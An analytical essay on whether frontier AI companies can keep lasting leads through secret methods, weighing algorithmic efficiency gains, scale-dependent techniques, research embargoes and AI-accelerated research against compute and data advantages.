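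Google may have fallen behind for reasons other than compute. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that by August Google had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines. Three engineers at Google DeepMind blamed the company for not prioritizing coding. If they are right, Google fell behind more because it gave coding too little attention than because it lacked a secret method.

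*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, presents a very different view of what the companies know. Published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, it gives Buck's estimate that working inside a leading AI company is as informative as seeing what outsiders will know 2.5 months later. Employees he asked gave similar estimates. However, he was thinking of information that helps with AI safety, and he already hears a lot of industry gossip, so the same secrets could be more useful to a competitor.

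Their examples are more useful here than the estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it, so at least three companies had the same secret at once. Buck has also heard that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was a real secret at OpenAI, which wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about it.

Buck and Anders doubt that companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models come close to closed ones with less compute and worse data. They add that distillation probably contributed a lot to those models, so the gap in methods may be larger than the gap in capability. Mertens and colleagues estimated developer effects, but their estimates for the leading companies are too imprecise to settle this.

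### How much a head start is worth

Aschenbrenner's tenfold moat depends on how fast methods improve and how long rivals take to copy them. If methods become $g$ times as efficient each year, and a rival gets each improvement $\tau$ years late, the leader's advantage in efficiency is

$$g^{\tau}$$

A common estimate of $g$, which RAND also uses, is about 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, when better data and post-training are included. The table uses two lags from the o1 case: R1 was released 4.3 months after o1-preview and 14 months after the first report on Q\*.

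| Yearly gain in efficiency | Advantage with a 4.3-month lag | Advantage with a 14-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 times | 2.3 times | 15 times |
| 50 times | 4.1 times | 96 times |

The leader never gets near a tenfold advantage with the shorter lag. It can with the longer lag of 14 months if methods improve as fast as Epoch AI guesses, but 14 months is an upper limit on the lag.

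The table probably overstates the value of secrecy for another reason. It is based on the assumption that efficiency rises because developers keep finding new methods, but part of the measured rise may come from using old, public methods at larger scale.

### Methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues came to this conclusion while trying to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer and changed one part at a time, such as the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) or how the model represents word order. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes reduced that compute by a factor of less than 2. Combining the changes with the switch from the older LSTM design reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7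 they got by multiplying the separate gains.

One set of experiments trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each design's results. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage over the LSTM grew too. The curve for a transformer without the main improvements since 2017 had almost the same slope as the curve for a modern one, which suggests that those improvements help about equally at every scale.

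At $10^{16}$ FLOP, all the changes together might be worth only about 20 times. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical budget in 2023, the total came to 3,360 times. It is the product of three gains:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with transformers, if developers divided their compute by the older Kaplan rule
- 3.7 times from the Chinchilla rule
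- 2.6 times from everything else, including mixture of experts

These gains multiply, so their shares make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total.

The total is very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the estimate relies on extending a curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the curves still fitted the results at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total would be 485 times with a 25% smaller difference between the two slopes, and 35,860 times with a 25% larger one. In either case, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule would still account for most of the total.

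### The same method at two budgets

The fitted curves show what a method like the transformer does for developers with different budgets. Both have the form

$$L(C) = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $C$ is the compute and 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove. For the LSTM, $A$ is 39.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.067. For the transformer, $A$ is 86.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.093. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. Divided by the transformer's own compute, this is the gain, which grows in proportion to

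$$C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

Ten times the compute makes the gain about 2.4 times as large. Suppose a small developer has $10^{20}$ FLOP and a large one has $10^{22}$.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $10^{20}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Removable error with an LSTM | 1.81 | 1.33 |
| Removable error with a transformer | 1.19 | 0.78 |
| Gain from the transformer | about 540 times | about 3,200 times |
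| Compute an LSTM would need to match it | $5.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

When both developers use LSTMs, the large one has 100 times the effective compute of the small one. This advantage grows to about 600 times, measured in LSTM terms, after both learn about the transformer, and the small developer still has the worse model even though it knows everything the large one does.

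That doesn't necessarily mean the small developer has fallen further behind. The difference between their errors shrinks slightly, from 0.48 to 0.41. Measured against other transformers, the large developer's advantage is still 100-fold, the same as its advantage in chips.

The table also supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. If only the small developer had the transformer, its model would beat the large developer's LSTM with a hundredth of the compute. A secret method that effective would be valuable, but Gundlach and colleagues find only one design change in a decade with such a large effect, and Google published it.

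### Who finds these methods first

Gundlach and colleagues point out that a developer could miss a method whose gain grows with compute, because it may look unimpressive in a small experiment. The companies with the most compute would then find such methods first, as well as gain the most from them.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that more recent methods also give gains that grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, increasing with compute. The estimates are 7 times at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one study and 20 times at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. These estimates conflict, and the true gain at the frontier may be quite different.

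Reinforcement learning on reasoning probably depends on scale too, because a weak base model rarely solves hard problems and so has few successes to learn from. Gundlach and colleagues measured how gains change with compute for pretraining, but Forethought stresses that nobody has done this for reinforcement learning on reasoning.

A method that depends on scale may not protect a leader for long, because large gains are hard to miss once a rival has enough compute. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer. If someone there built a bad one in 2026, it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but its builder would still notice the gain. Such a method should therefore separate rich companies from poor ones much more than it separates rich companies from each other.

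The other reason is that people often find the idea for a new method in small experiments. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* observes that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale, though DeepSeek had far less compute than Meta. In a discussion of the paper, a critic objects that researchers developed the three largest advances it identifies at tiny scale, but grants that the versions in today's models probably needed larger experiments. A company with moderate compute may therefore find the idea and still need time to make it work in a large model.

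### What companies no longer publish

The transformer spread because Google published it in 2017. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," a Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times*, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company had held back work that showed Google's models in a bad light.

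Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* reports DeepMind's reply that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The number of papers matters less here than which ones come out late. A six-month embargo could matter if rivals can't work out a method for themselves. But DeepSeek followed o1-preview in less than six months without a paper to work from, so rivals who can work out a method may have it before the embargo ends.

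Even a full paper leaves out knowledge that people get only by training models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Their version of GPT-3, whose design had been public for six years, became unstable on one of the datasets. Larger runs can fail in more ways, and Patel and his co-author argue that much research on model design has made it possible to use large amounts of compute at all. A rival that copies the design but not the fixes may lose weeks to failed runs.

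The choice of training data may be even easier to hide. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better datasets gave a gain of 12.0 over the whole period, while better model recipes gave 3.7. All of these datasets were public, so the result shows how much data work can help but doesn't measure how much any company keeps secret. Large models may also gain less from careful selection, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Still, Buck and Anders note that even open-weight developers keep their data mixes secret, and a customer can't read the mix off the finished model.

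Secrecy doesn't always succeed. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) recalls that in 2023 a hacker stole information about how OpenAI's researchers design models from the company's internal communications. It also describes how a company can make its secrets safer by keeping the model itself in-house. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it planned to wait months before releasing it. But within days Google DeepMind announced the same result with its own model. Keeping the model private stopped rivals from copying it, but not from reaching the same result independently.

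### AI systems that do research

A leader could also stay ahead by finding new methods faster than rivals can copy the old ones. Delaney and Acharya argue that a company with a model that speeds up research has a strong reason not to sell it. Buck and Anders see few important secrets today but think this could change their view. A company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release models, and gossip might stop reaching outsiders.

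Under the formula $g^{\tau}$, a tenfold advantage over rivals 4.3 months behind requires methods to become more than 600 times as efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, research would have to advance nearly three times as fast as Epoch AI's best guess and nearly six times as fast as the common estimate of threefold a year. The advantage also depends on rivals copying no faster than they do now, although they too can use AI systems to reconstruct a method.

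Anthropic estimates that Mythos Preview speeds up its overall progress by less than a factor of two, which falls short of this. Whether a speed-up would keep growing depends on how much additional research effort improves efficiency. If doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, better AI systems produce still better ones at a growing rate, but if efficiency less than doubles, the process slows down. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Some assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year. Epoch AI considers that figure too low, and a higher one makes runaway progress more likely. But if the largest gains appear only at larger scale, researchers also need more chips, however capable their AI systems are.

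Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought estimated that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven if compute had been fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Data could be another limit, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would slow an acceleration without stopping it. Automated researchers may be particularly good at improving datasets, because they can train small models on many versions and compare the results.

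Public scores up to the summer of 2026 show no self-sustaining acceleration. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scored 162.5. That is a rate of 15 points a year, close to the usual 14. The index could miss an acceleration that had only just begun or that companies had not made public. It also measures capability rather than research speed, so AI systems could already be doing useful research that only offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

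### What would show that a method had held

The clearest sign of a lasting lead would be that a rival with at least as much compute as the leader has tried to match it for a year and still can't. Even GPT-4's lead lasted just under a year. The comparison should use private tests, so that training for a public benchmark can't hide the gap. If the leader discloses when its staff first had the model, the year should start then.

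A longer lag for Chinese developers would not be enough to show that a new method gave a lasting lead, because US restrictions on their access to chips could also explain the lag. Meta's slow response to o1-preview doesn't show this either, since DeepSeek had published a working method long before Meta caught up.

The evidence would be much stronger if the method later became public. If rivals had been stuck for a year and then caught up within a few months of a leak or a paper, the missing method had probably held them back. If they stayed behind, the leader's compute, data or engineering would better explain the lead.

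Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE could become an example of a lasting lead from a new method, since chips are a smaller obstacle for protein models than for language models. If developers of open models still can't match its published results by February 2027, a year after the announcement, a secret method will be a plausible reason, as will any private experimental data the company used. Isomorphic could make this comparison much more reliable by letting outsiders run IsoDDE on newly solved structures.
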